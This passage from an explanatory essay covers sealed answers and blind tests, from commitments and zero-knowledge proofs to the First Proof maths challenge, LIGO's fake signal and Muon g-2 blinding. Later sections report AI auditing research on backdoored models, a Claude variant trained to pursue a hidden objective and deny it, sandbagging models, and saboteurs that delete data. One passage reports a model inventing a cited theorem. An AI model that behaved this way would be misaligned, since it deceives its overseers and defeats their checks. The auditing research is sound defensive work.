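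The archive could use the same procedure to deal with the sponsor's nephew. The judges would mark numbered entries, publish hashes of their verdicts, and then learn the names. This would also prevent judges from waiting to see each other's marks before deciding. But the hash can't prove that a judge didn't know who wrote an entry. The nephew may have told his uncle what he wrote, and a language model may recognise another model's style. Pardasani and Singh programmed the judge not to receive the name before committing, so outsiders also have to trust that program. Their demonstration shows that the steps work, but it ran on Anvil, software for testing such ledgers on a single computer, so it doesn't give the public an independent record.

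Their evidence that judges need this is weaker than their case for the method. They had seven models score answers to 58 questions, with and without the author's name. Some differences were large. On questions about the rivalry over computer chips, one judge scored answers by the Indian model Sarvam M seven points higher when it was shown the author's name. But in the two main groups of questions, factual and subjective, they list 36 combinations of judge and author, and only three differences are significant at the usual 5 per cent level, when chance alone would produce about two. They also report results for smaller groups of questions and for merged ones, which makes chance findings more likely. If they had preregistered the groups and comparisons, readers would know how seriously to take the seven-point difference.

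### What a zero-knowledge proof could add

Everything described so far depends on opening the sealed file. Until then, solvers have to trust that it contains a proper answer, and Jane Street's entrants still don't know whether the backdoors in models 2 and 3 ever worked. A *zero-knowledge proof* could give solvers evidence earlier by convincing them that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Peggy used one to convince Vic that she had solved a puzzle, and the audits that Luck and colleagues studied also use them.

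A short one works with the Pedersen commitment, c = g^m h^r, where m is the number of the altered photograph. The archive can prove that it knows m and r without revealing either:

1. The archive picks two random numbers, s and u, and sends t = g^s h^u.
2. The reader replies with a random number e.
3. The archive sends y = s + em and z = u + er, both modulo q.
4. The reader checks that g^y h^z = t c^e.

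In the earlier example, with g = 4 and h = 28 modulo 83, the archive committed to photograph 17 with r = 9 and published 81. If it picks s = 10 and u = 20, it sends t = 17. If the reader replies with e = 3, the archive sends y = 20 and z = 6, the remainders of 61 and 47 after division by 41. Both sides of the check then come to 30.

An archive that could answer two different values of e for the same t could also calculate m, by dividing the difference between its two y's by the difference between the two e's, and r from the z's in the same way. So an archive that knows no opening can answer at most one value of e, and succeeds only if the reader picks that value. Anyone who knows e in advance can choose y and z at random and calculate a t to fit. The reader could therefore have produced an exchange that looks just like the real one without the archive, and so learns nothing about the photograph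 from it.

This proof shows only that the archive could open the commitment to some number. Longer proofs can show that the number lies between 1 and 40. The archive can avoid talking to each reader by computing e as a hash, instead of waiting for someone to choose it, and publishing the whole proof next to the commitment. The hash has to cover c as well as t. Otherwise, a cheat can choose t, compute e, pick any y and z, and then work out a c that passes the check, without knowing how to open it.

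Professionals make this kind of mistake too. OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) describes six systems for proving that a program ran correctly, including Jolt, Nexus and Binius64, that didn't always hash the claim to be proved before computing their challenges, so an attacker could prove false statements. An organiser who adds a zero-knowledge proof to a contest therefore asks the public to trust much more complicated software than a hash function.

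With sound software, Vulcora could have proved that its commitment contained a sentence, a reply and the number of one of its six sealed models, and that the model gave that reply to that sentence. Solvers would then have known that a real answer existed. Jane Street could still prove the same about models 2 and 3 without revealing the triggers, though the proof would need far more computing for a model with 671 billion weights than for one with 135 million.

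One run is enough to show that a trigger works, but showing that a decoy has no backdoor would mean checking every possible input. SmolLM2 has a vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens, which gives more than 10^93 inputs of twenty tokens. Vulcora could instead prove that it made each decoy with a published program that plants no backdoor, and readers could inspect the program. The archive has no such option for its photographs. It can prove that its sealed number is between 1 and 40, but the public has to wait for the negatives for evidence that photograph 17 is the altered one.

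## Does sealing help when a correct answer can take many forms?

Vulcora wanted one exact sentence, so anyone could check an entry by comparing it with the sealed answer. Proofs can't be checked this way, because two correct proofs of the same statement may have hardly a line in common. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians still sealed ten proofs, published the questions, and invited people to try them on AI systems. They called the challenge First Proof and wanted to learn whether such systems can answer research questions without an expert's help.

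### Ten questions from unpublished research

Each question in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) came up in the research of a team member, who had since found a proof of about five pages or less and had not posted it online or presented it in a talk. Most were lemmas, smaller results proved on the way to a larger theorem. The questions came from fields as different as topology, spectral graph theory and numerical linear algebra.

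Over a few weeks the organisers tried about twenty candidate questions on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro. They dropped a question if a model found an existing answer that the organisers hadn't known about, or if the models couldn't restate the question correctly from a one-page description. Each question's author had to agree to release a proof on time, and nobody could contribute more than one question. The ten chosen questions aren't a random sample of research mathematics, so answering two of them doesn't show that a system can prove a fifth of all lemmas. The organisers said the list was too short to be a benchmark, and they set no formal grading scheme.

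Trying the questions on commercial models also disclosed them to the companies. The organisers switched off the setting that lets companies train on chats, but Google kept the chats for three days and OpenAI for thirty. There is no evidence that either company looked at the questions early, and the organisers tried to keep the proofs private.

### What the encryption guaranteed

On 5 February the organisers published the questions, posted the encrypted proofs on their website, and promised to release the proofs on 13 February. Encryption hid the proofs as long as the key stayed secret. It is less clear how well it prevented the organisers from changing the proofs later, since they name no cipher in their paper and mention no separate hash. With some modern ciphers, they could have prepared a file that decrypts to either of two proofs, but only if they had written both before posting the file.

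Preparing alternative answers would not have helped the organisers much. Eight of the ten questions ask for a yes or a no, so an organiser who sealed a proof of each answer would have sealed at least one false proof, which other mathematicians could expose. The director of the photographic archive could use prepared alternatives more easily, because nobody else can tell whether he has named the right photograph.

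In mathematics, binding matters more for showing who had an idea. Without it, an organiser whose proof had a gap could copy the missing step from an entry and claim to have had it all along. Tamara Kolda, who wrote question 10, found that an AI system's answer was better than hers and said openly that she planned to borrow from it. Her sealed solution preserves the version without the borrowed idea. In March the organisers added all ten proofs to their paper and stated that these were identical to the encrypted ones. To check this, a reader needs the key and a copy of the encrypted files saved before the release.

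The seal covered only the files, and some of the ideas in them were already public. Martin Hairer, who wrote question 1, had once posted a very short sketch of a proof on his homepage. Kolda read the AI system's answer to her question, then searched the web and found the answer's main idea in an earlier paper. Question 9 extends a theorem that its author, Joe Kileel, had published with two colleagues in 2024.

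### The organisers' own tests

On 4 and 5 February the organisers gave the questions to Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. They used two prompts, one of which told the model not to search the web. On 13 February they published the proofs and their comments on the best answers. Only the answers to questions 9 and 10 were essentially correct.

The model's answers to questions 9 and 10 both differed from the sealed proofs. For question 9, the model found the same equations as Kileel but used a different argument to show that they worked. Question 10 asked for an efficient way to solve a large system of equations, and the model's method needed less computation than Kolda's. A marker who treated Kolda's solution as the standard would have taken marks off an answer that improved on it.

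Rejecting the wrong answers took expertise. In question 3, Lauren Williams asked for a random process that settles into a particular distribution. A standard method, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, produces such a process for any distribution whose formula is known, so she ruled out processes described by the polynomials in her formula. Some answers replaced the polynomials with an equivalent formula and applied the algorithm to that. They followed the wording of her rule but defeated its purpose, and she counted them as trivial.

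Mohammed Abouzaid could see at once that the answers to question 8 must contain a gap, because the models had made separate choices at each corner and edge of a surface without checking that the choices fitted together. He still had to read one of the answers carefully to locate its error. He thought long calculations could repair it, so the answer had some value even though it was wrong. Shmuel Weinberger rejected a family of answers to question 7 with a single example from the literature, which has every property the AI proofs relied on but doesn't satisfy their conclusion.

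Sealed proofs help a judge find the hard part. Paul Nelson knew from his own solution to question 2 that the crucial step is showing that a certain integral isn't zero. He checked that step in ChatGPT's answer and traced the failure to a "standard" result that is never true. But this works only when an entry follows roughly the same route as the sealed proof.

### What solvers claimed, and when

OpenAI published its attempts on 14 February, a day after the organisers' release date, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. It had mostly used a model still in training. On the advice of experts, it thought its answers to questions 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10 had a high chance of being correct. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also included question 2, for a total of six.

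The Sociable presents six as the later figure, but Gazzetta.gr's *Πέρασε η AI το πιο δύσκολο τεστ μαθηματικών*, a Greek news report of 16 February, already mentions the claim of six. The Greek report adds that experts had found a possible gap in at least one of the proofs. OpenAI may therefore have first claimed six and withdrawn question 2 after the organisers' proofs came out.

Google DeepMind claimed that its system Aletheia had solved six of the ten autonomously. The source for this is weak, since *DeepMind and OpenAI autonomously tackle First Proof* is a blog post consisting of a conversation with a chatbot. It was written after the organisers announced a second batch on 14 March, so it can't establish whether DeepMind had its proofs before the release.

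*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) gives better evidence about one of Aletheia's answers. It describes an AI agent for checking proofs and examines two versions of Aletheia's answer to question 7, the first with a well-hidden fatal error and the second valid. Before giving the faulty version to the agent, the researchers cut a second argument that depended on the first. They also added an assumption about the groups in the question that specialists leave unstated, because the agent might otherwise have reported its absence as the error. The agent can't yet replace human checkers, because it needed this much preparation from people who already knew where the error was.

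Three other participants claimed answers to questions 3 and 10 after the challenge closed. In *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, Armstrong, Kempe and Munos describe both answers as "under audit".

The organisers didn't grade any of these submissions, and left participants to discuss them in an online forum. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, they found some of the solutions nearly impossible to vet. There is therefore no official count to compare with the companies' own. Solvers who waited until the release to publish avoided spoiling the challenge for others, but by then anyone could read the organisers' proofs, so a publication date of 14 February doesn't show that an entry was finished on the 12th. A solver can show that by posting a dated hash of the entry before the release.

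### Help that a proof doesn't reveal

Even a correct and reliably dated proof may rely heavily on human help. A journalist quoted in the introduction to Kolda's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* wrote that several submissions seemed to come from weeklong dialogues that mathematicians had checked, and that the rules forbade human mathematical input. The Sociable reports the same rule and says that experts had worked alongside OpenAI's models. Pachocki conceded that OpenAI's method "leaves a lot to be desired". However, the organisers' paper had only asked participants to share a complete transcript if possible, and the organisers later acknowledged that they had not enforced any rules.

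A human can help by suggesting the central idea, pointing to a faulty step, or only choosing among finished attempts. Even choosing can greatly change the result. Suppose a model proves a certain lemma in one attempt out of ten. An expert who reads twenty independent attempts has a chance of 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent, of finding a correct proof. The model wrote every line of that proof, but a user who asks once has only a one in ten chance of getting a correct one, and may not be able to recognise it.

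Hashing doesn't help here, because a hash fixes the text of an entry but doesn't show who thought of it. A transcript is better evidence, but a solver can leave out the conversations that came before it. Knowing what went into a run requires someone other than the solver to control it.

### How the second batch was run

The organisers drew this conclusion themselves. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report a test of ten new problems. The First Proof Foundation, a non-profit they had set up, ran the test between March and June.

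This time the organisers invited other mathematicians to supply the problems, with proofs of up to eight pages. Contributors promised not to work for AI companies from March to September, and could try their problems on AI models only through a service that kept no data. In late April the organisers used such a service to test the candidate problems on several versions of ChatGPT, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7, with a limit of thirty minutes. They discarded two problems whose answers followed quickly from published work. They kept ten, chosen to balance fields, places and expected difficulty, and the models solved none of these.

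Unlike in the first batch, an expert also refereed each human proof, and contributors revised some of them as a result. An advantage of sealing is that an error in a sealed proof stays there until the opening, when everyone can see it. But judges who trust the sealed proof too readily may reject a correct entry that contradicts it.

Each contributor also wrote a statement in advance about how novel and difficult their problem was, since any problem can look easy once a machine has solved it. Richard Schwartz had adapted problem 2 from his own proof of a famous conjecture about paper Möbius bands. He wrote that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that didn't resemble his. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his published proof. Sam Payne and Jidong Wang gave a sufficiently advanced system a 40 to 50 per cent chance of completing the last step of problem 8, and no system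 completed it. The organisers published these statements with the results on 10 June and don't mention an earlier hash, so readers have to trust them that the statements were written first.

Only publicly available models could take part, either alone or inside a *harness*, which is software that calls a model many times and checks or combines its answers. Each system's developers handed their code to the organisers, who gave it all ten problems at once, ran it on rented computers for up to 24 hours, and allowed no further contact. The organisers describe the systems' autonomy as "near-guaranteed". They couldn't observe everything, because the models themselves ran on the companies' servers.

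Thirty referees then met at Harvard for two days. They read the solutions under animal names such as Ocelot and Badger, and at least two referees judged each solution. They could call a solution essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. To separate minor from major errors, the organisers asked whether the referee would trust a competent specialist to fix the mistake without checking the correction. This is a sensible rule for answers that can't be matched against a key, because it replaces a vague question about quality with one about what the referee would do next.

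The editors, who knew which system had written each solution, made the final decisions. The foundation had also accepted unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, some of which went towards research funding for the referees. It published the referees' reports, the solutions and the logs, so other mathematicians can check whether the editors' knowledge or the donations affected the verdicts.

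### What the referees found

At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems, where a pass means essentially flawless or in need of minor revisions. The editors' decisions add up as follows:

| System | Passed | Of these, essentially flawless | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 of 9 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot harness (UCLA) | 5 of 10 | 1 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 of 10 | 2 | $117 |
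| Momus (Princeton) | 1 of 10 | 0 | about $1,014 |

ProofCouncil has only nine results because errors on OpenAI's side stopped it from answering problem 6, which ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* therefore gives the best score as "six or seven". The UCLA harness, built on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, passed the same five problems as that model alone but cost about forty times as much. Momus had technical faults during its run, so its score may understate what it can do.

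Problem 9 asked for a combinatorial interpretation of certain numbers, meaning a kind of object that the numbers count. Three systems passed, each with a different kind of object, and the human solution used a fourth. Nobody could have listed all the acceptable answers in advance, the way an organiser can for a station clock.

For problem 3, even the sealed answer was incomplete. A company's shareholders, who may hold different numbers of shares, each vote yes with probability p, independently of the others. The task is to find every p for which, however the shares are divided, the yes voters hold at least a proportion p of the shares with probability at least p. With three equal shareholders and p = 0.35, at least two must vote yes, which happens with a probability of only about 0.28, so 0.35 fails. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who set the problem, had proved that every p up to 10^(−46)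 works and suspected that every p up to 1/3 does.

ProofCouncil's answer showed that p fails everywhere between 1/3 and 1 except at 1/2. It also proved that p works if it equals 1/n for any positive whole number n, or 2/n for any whole number n from 6 upwards. It missed the connection with an older conjecture, which the human authors had used to get their result for very small p. Each answer therefore covers values the other doesn't. The referees passed ProofCouncil's answer with minor revisions and thought part of it was new.

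Some failures would have fooled a reader who only checked that the argument held together. On problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro attributed a theorem to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem, and deduced the answer from that theorem in a few steps. All three referees noticed that the model had invented the theorem, which does not appear in Guth's paper and was essentially the statement the model had to prove.

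Referees found it harder to agree on problem 8, where ProofCouncil's solution relied on a supposedly known fact that isn't in the literature. The referees thought the fact was probably true and spent a long time looking for a proof. They debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions, and the editors rejected it.

The grades also mixed different kinds of faults. Several solutions to problem 2 followed Schwartz's paper almost line by line, down to the letters in his diagrams, without credit. Abouzaid and colleagues write that a journal would have flagged this as plagiarism in a human submission. But they had told referees not to grade a correct and comprehensible proof below minor revisions, so these solutions passed. That rule is reasonable for testing whether the systems can produce correct mathematics, but too lenient for testing whether they can write publishable papers.

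A third batch in October dealt with this by scoring correctness, exposition and attribution separately (First Proof, *Third Batch*, 2026). It also gave negative marks for wrong answers, so submitting nothing was better than bluffing. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil answered nine of ten new problems correctly for $1,888, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered seven by itself for $36. Each problem was solved by at least one system. Only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations. The results can't safely be compared directly with June's because the problems were different and the models were newer, but the improvement is large for four months.

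### Open challenges and controlled tests

The best argument for an open challenge is that a controlled test measures only the systems its organisers admit, used in the way they allow. A system may fail because of those restrictions. Armstrong and colleagues' first lesson is that one prompt isn't enough, and a mathematician who works with an AI system for a week may get much further than a program that has one attempt. Organisers of the second batch turned down offers to test companies' unreleased models, according to The FAS Current, because Williams and her colleagues wanted to inform the public about models it could use. The first batch had no such restriction, and OpenAI entered a model that was still in training. When somebody publishes a valid proof in an open challenge, other mathematicians can check it without trusting the solver or the organiser, and they learn that a person and a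 machine together can solve the problem.

An open challenge doesn't show what the machine can do by itself, which was the question First Proof set out to answer. This is the best argument for controlled tests. Even the best referees can't tell from a finished proof how much humans helped. Solvers in an open challenge can also publish only their successes. The organisers of the second batch published all thirty-nine solutions, including the nineteen that the editors had rejected. Without those nineteen, readers would have had a much better impression of the systems.

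This limits the scale of controlled tests. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) criticises First Proof for having few questions and relying on manual grading, and favours problems that a program can check. FrontierMath, an earlier set of hard problems, makes automatic checking possible by asking for a number or a formula. A hash would seal such answers well, but a solver can reach the right number by bad reasoning, and many research questions don't end in a number. A program can also check each step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, but somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original question.

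The controlled results deserve more weight than anything from February as evidence of what AI systems do on their own. The organisers also kept an open version, for which they planned to publish two further problems on 17 June and the solutions a week later. They asked participants for complete transcripts and a record of the cost, which they would not verify. A public seal is more useful in the open version because everyone has the problems for a week before the proofs appear. In the controlled runs, the systems received the problems only when the timed run began, and the organisers could protect the proofs by keeping them offline until the runs had finished.

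## How much does a match with a sealed answer prove about detection?

A solver can match a sealed answer through a working method or a lucky guess, and opening the answer doesn't show which. A match is good evidence of skill only if luck would rarely produce one. That depends on how many answers are possible, how many people are guessing, and whether the organiser could have changed the answer. Physicists have used blind tests to check their own searches and measurements, and AI researchers now use them to test whether auditors can detect hidden behaviour in language models.

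### The likelihood ratio

Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with a *likelihood ratio*. For a match with a sealed answer, it is

(probability of a match if the method works) ÷ (probability of a match without it).

To update the odds they gave the method before the test, readers can multiply those odds by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the match is no evidence.

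Suppose an organiser hides one backdoored model among six, as Vulcora did, and asks only which one it is. A developer enters a scanner that would pick the right model 90 per cent of the time if it works as advertised. A random guess is right one time in six, so a correct answer has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ (1/6) = 5.4. A reader who had given the scanner one chance in twenty of working, or odds of 1 to 19, should now give it odds of 5.4 to 19, a probability of about 22 per cent. If the scanner passes a second test with six fresh models, the ratios multiply to 29 and the reader's estimate rises to about 61 per cent. A third pass raises it to 89 per cent.

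One pass is weak evidence of detection because many guessers would also pass. If 100 people each pick a model at random, about 17 will be right.

An exact long sentence is far harder to recover by luck. Suppose a solver could narrow the trigger down to a billion equally likely sentences. A match would then have a likelihood ratio of 500 million for a method that works half the time. The ratio never gets this high because a solver can also match the answer by seeing a leaked copy or knowing the organiser. If readers think there is one chance in a thousand that this happened, the ratio is only about 500. Once luck is negligible, the organiser can strengthen the test by guarding the answer better, but making the answer longer adds almost nothing.

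An organiser who can change the answer weakens the evidence in the same way. Suppose the organiser of the six-model contest wants the developer to win and has not committed to an answer. If the entry is wrong, he changes the answer to match it with probability m. The probability of a match is then 1/6 + 5m/6 if the developer is guessing and 0.9 + 0.1m if the scanner works.

| Chance that the organiser moves the answer | Match by luck | Match with a working scanner | Likelihood ratio |
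|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17% | 90% | 5.4 |
| 10% | 25% | 91% | 3.6 |
| 50% | 58% | 95% | 1.6 |
| 90% | 92% | 99% | 1.1 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 |

The effect on the exact sentence is much greater. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the organiser adopts whatever sentence the solver submits, the likelihood ratio falls from 500 million to 5.5. A binding commitment therefore adds most when the result would otherwise look most impressive. A vague entry is also weak evidence, because it is likely to match even without detection. A remark that would have fitted nine photographs in ten has a likelihood ratio of at most 1.1.

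### Many solvers and many entries

A test with many items is harder to pass by luck. Suppose an organiser prepares twenty models and tosses a coin for each to decide whether to give it a backdoor. A solver who guesses will get about ten right. The chance of getting fifteen or more right is

(15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) ÷ 2^20 = 21,700 ÷ 1,048,576,

or about 2.1 per cent. The numbers on the left count the ways to get exactly fifteen, sixteen and so on up to twenty right. A method that judges each model correctly 90 per cent of the time would reach fifteen almost always, so for a single solver this result has a likelihood ratio of about 48.

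But if 100 people guess independently, the chance that at least one gets fifteen or more right is 1 − 0.979^100, or about 88 per cent. The announcement that somebody reached fifteen therefore has a ratio of at most 1/0.88, or about 1.1. A newspaper that interviews only the winner would present this result as if its ratio were 48.

The organiser can allow for the number of solvers by raising the pass mark. With a mark of eighteen, the chance that any of 100 guessers passes is about 2 per cent, but a solver with the 90 per cent method passes only 68 per cent of the time. It's usually better to keep the lower mark and give everyone who reaches it a second sealed set of twenty models. A lucky guesser has only a 2.1 per cent chance of passing again, while a solver with the 90 per cent method will nearly always pass.

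Extra entries have the same effect as extra solvers. If each of the 100 guessers sends ten independent entries for the twenty models, the chance that at least one of the thousand entries reaches even the higher mark of eighteen is about 18 per cent. Organisers should therefore limit the number of entries and publish how many they received, including the failures.

### Decoys and false alarms

In a contest without decoys, a solver who calls every model backdoored gets a perfect score. With decoys, the organiser can measure both the share of backdoored models that a method flags and the share of clean models it flags by mistake, called the *false-positive rate*. Dividing the first share by the second gives the likelihood ratio of a flag.

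A scanner that flags 95 per cent of backdoored models and 5 per cent of clean ones is 19 times as likely to flag a backdoored model as a clean one. Suppose a company runs it on 100,000 models from a public website, 100 of which are backdoored. The scanner will flag 95 of those, but also 4,995 clean models, so fewer than 2 per cent of its alarms will be right. A contest in which half of the models are backdoored doesn't show this problem, because the same scanner's alarms would be right 95 per cent of the time.

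Establishing a low false-positive rate takes many decoys. A scanner that raises no alarm on ten decoys could still have a false-positive rate of 26 per cent, since a scanner with that rate would raise no alarm on ten decoys about one time in twenty. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 5 per cent, the organiser needs 59 decoys with no alarms.

The decoys also have to be plausible. If they are untouched originals, a scanner can pass just by detecting that someone has altered a model. But honest users also train models for many purposes, and that training leaves odd habits behind.

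### The blind injection at LIGO and Virgo

Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space caused by violent events such as the collision of two dead stars. In 2010 nobody had detected one directly. The LIGO observatories in the United States and the Virgo observatory in Italy were looking for them, but noise in the detectors can resemble a weak signal. Analysts already tested their programs with many simulated signals. According to LIGO, they also agreed to a further test in which a few chosen members could secretly add fake signals to the detectors, or add none, and put a record of what they had done in a "Blind Injection Envelope", to be opened when the searches were complete.

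In September 2010, an automatic alert woke a graduate student at 2:40 a.m., as he later recounted in Nautilus. LIGO members nicknamed the event the Big Dog because it seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major. LIGO alerted the Swift space telescope and partners who ran robotic telescopes in the southern hemisphere, and they photographed the sky over the following days, according to Laser Focus World's *False alarm raises integrity of LIGO report*. The analysts estimated that noise would produce a signal this strong only about once in 7,000 years. They spent months checking the signal and wrote a paper announcing the discovery of a neutron star spiralling into a black hole.

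On 14 March 2011 the two collaborations met in Arcadia, California. Shortly after they approved the paper, their leaders revealed that the signal was fake, according to the announcement Fairhurst reproduces in *The Big Dog "GW event"!*. Abadie, Abbott and colleagues (2011) report in *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* that they found no gravitational waves after removing the injection.

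The match is strong evidence that the search worked on this signal, because the analysts picked out the right moment from an observing run of about fifteen months. The test also covered things that simulated signals can't, such as whether hundreds of scientists could agree on what counts as a discovery. In a later talk published by LIGO (2017), a participant said the collaboration had settled its standards of evidence for the first time. He thought the scheme worked because it gave all members a reason to doubt what they were inclined to believe. Since the leaders might have planted the signal, sceptics couldn't dismiss it as noise and enthusiasts couldn't be sure it was real.

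Finding one strong signal doesn't show how often the search would find weaker ones, so the analysts relied on their many ordinary simulations for that. The fake signal also had a shape that physicists had calculated in advance, so finding it doesn't show that the search would detect a wave of an unexpected kind. The imitation was imperfect, because the team had generated it with old software that reversed its sign in one of the data streams.

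A blind injection can also expose a weakness in the rules. In an earlier run, the organisers planted a short burst and a signal from two spiralling objects. An automatic quality check rejected the second because the ground at one LIGO site was shaking too much. According to *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010), the analysts would probably have pursued a real candidate like this by showing that the shaking hadn't caused it. Without the planted signal, they might not have learned that their check could reject a good candidate.

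Outsiders had to trust the few people who prepared the envelope, but those people had little reason to cheat, because revealing that the signal was fake meant the collaboration lost its discovery. GWOSC's *S6 Compact Binary Coalescence Hardware Injections*, the public record of the planted signals, lists the times of six blind injections and trial injections in that run. The last, on 16 September 2010, is the Big Dog. Anyone can now download the data and look for it.

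### The hidden clock of the Muon g-2 experiment

The Muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab sealed part of its measuring apparatus instead of planting a signal. A muon is a heavier relative of the electron that behaves like a tiny magnet, and its magnetic axis turns as it circles in a magnetic field. Physicists can predict the rate of turning very precisely, so a different measured rate could be a sign of unknown particles. An earlier experiment at Brookhaven had measured a rate that differed from the prediction by a little over two parts in a million.

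With a gap this small, analysts who know what result to expect can steer towards it without meaning to. They choose which data to discard and which corrections to apply, and they may look harder for mistakes when the result is surprising. To prevent this, two people outside the collaboration set the experiment's main clock slightly off its nominal frequency and kept the true value secret. If the clock ran ten parts per million slow, for example, every rate measured with it would come out ten parts per million too high. The analysts could compare their results with one another's, but not with the prediction.

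In February 2021, after finishing the analysis, the members voted to open the envelope. They entered the true frequency into their program, and the result agreed with Brookhaven's. If analysts could have kept making corrections until the two experiments agreed, agreement would have been likely whether or not the measurement was right, so its likelihood ratio would have been close to 1. The hidden frequency made an accidental agreement unlikely.

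This test doesn't measure the physicists' ability to find a hidden feature, because the clock only concealed how close they were to the expected value. It couldn't catch errors that didn't depend on anyone's expectations, such as a wrong calibration of the magnetic field. It also couldn't show that the prediction was right. Theorists have since revised it, and most of its disagreement with the measurement has gone.

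### Anthropic's hidden-objective game

AI researchers run a similar test called an *auditing game*. A red team (the organiser) trains a model with a secret flaw, and a blue team (the solver) tries to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described a game in which the secret flaw was an objective. During training, a program called a reward model scores a language model's answers in place of human judges. The red team taught a version of Claude that reward models have 52 strange preferences, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, all of them invented. It then trained the model to satisfy these preferences and to deny doing so.

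Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that had the model's weights and a sample of its training data found the objective. The fourth could only send it prompts and failed despite a long effort, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, attributes the successes largely to the training data. Teams that could search the data could find documents describing the invented preferences, but an outside auditor would rarely have them.

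A team would be very unlikely to name such a specific objective by luck, so the three successes are good evidence that the teams' methods worked on this model. The comparison between the teams is weaker evidence. If one of the four teams was bound to fail and access made no difference, the team without access still had a one in four chance of being the one that failed. The game also had no decoys. All four teams knew that the model had a hidden objective, so none could show that it would not have reported one in a model that had none.

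People can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes the same game played by AI agents, which can repeat it because the company can start each run from the same state. A single agent found the objective in 13 per cent of runs. It often stuck to an early theory, as the Jane Street entrants had. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42 per cent. If single-agent runs were independent, ten of them would include at least one right answer about 75 per cent of the time, but the pooled system still has to recognise which answer is right. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agents, so their success rates may be lower on a new one.

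In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues reported in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* that they had trained Meta's Llama 3.3 to have the same hidden objective, using a simpler method. When Marks and colleagues made their original model write the user's next message, 1.2 per cent of samples revealed information about the objective. When they made it complete a text about the assistant's strange behaviour, 11.4 per cent did. Both rates were almost zero on the new model. A technique that passes one sealed test may therefore fail on another model with the same secret, even if nobody designed that model to defeat it.

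### Audits with decoys

The UK's AI Security Institute set its own red and blue teams against each other in a game about *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately performs badly to hide what it can do. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes five models, of which two were sandbaggers and three were decoys. The red team gave two of the decoys distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives or suddenly changing language. The blue team had the weights of all five models but wasn't allowed to train them in the first phase.

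After 160 hours of work, the blue team had classified one of the five models correctly. It flagged all three decoys and one of the two sandbaggers, and recommended the other sandbagger, code-named Cedar, as the only model fit for release. In a second phase, the team had 80 more hours and could train the models. A single worked example made Cedar's scores jump, which exposed it. The team also cleared one decoy and, wrongly, the other sandbagger, so it finished with two of the five right. Its confidence that the two cleared models were sandbagging had fallen to 49 per cent for each, just below the 50 per cent threshold for clearing a model.

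Without the decoys, the first phase of the game would have looked like a partial success, because the blue team had caught one of two sandbaggers. The decoys also revealed a weakness in the training method that nothing else could have shown. The method restored the full performance of both sandbaggers when the researchers applied it properly, but it sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so it is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Taylor and colleagues warn that one blue team and ten models, including those from a trial game, are too few to estimate how reliable any method is.

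Anthropic's auditors did much better in an easier game. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes three models that the company had trained to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and two that it hadn't. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, either per model or in total, and Bowman, who plays a similar part in the company's real audits, had two hours to review the results. He classified all five models correctly. He put the chance that a model was trying to harm the company above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for each of the other two.

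The automated agent alone would have exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but it left them out of its summaries, and they didn't stand out in its average scores, which also covered thousands of merely odd conversations. Bowman found these examples by reading the highest-scoring conversations. Treutlein and colleagues stress that nobody had trained these saboteurs to hide, so the result doesn't show that the audit would catch a careful one.

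The simplest design uses a pair of models, one altered and one not, so a guess is right half the time. In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025), the red team trained small image classifiers to mistake any picture with a red triangle in one corner for a truck. The blue team picked the altered model in 9 of 15 pairs by comparing the two models' internal workings, and in 11 of 15 by looking at which pixels influenced the classification. A third method, which nudges each image in the direction most likely to cause a mistake, was right 82 per cent of the time. It reached 100 per cent after a hint that led the team to look only at trucks, though it never recovered the triangle.

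The small numbers make luck a serious rival explanation for several of these scores:

| Test | Correct | Chance of doing at least as well by tossing coins |
|---|---|---|
| Treutlein and colleagues | 5 of 5 | 3% |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | 1 of 5 | 97% |
| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | 2 of 5 | 81% |
| Balappanawar and colleagues, internal workings | 9 of 15 | 30% |
| Balappanawar and colleagues, influential pixels | 11 of 15 | 6% |

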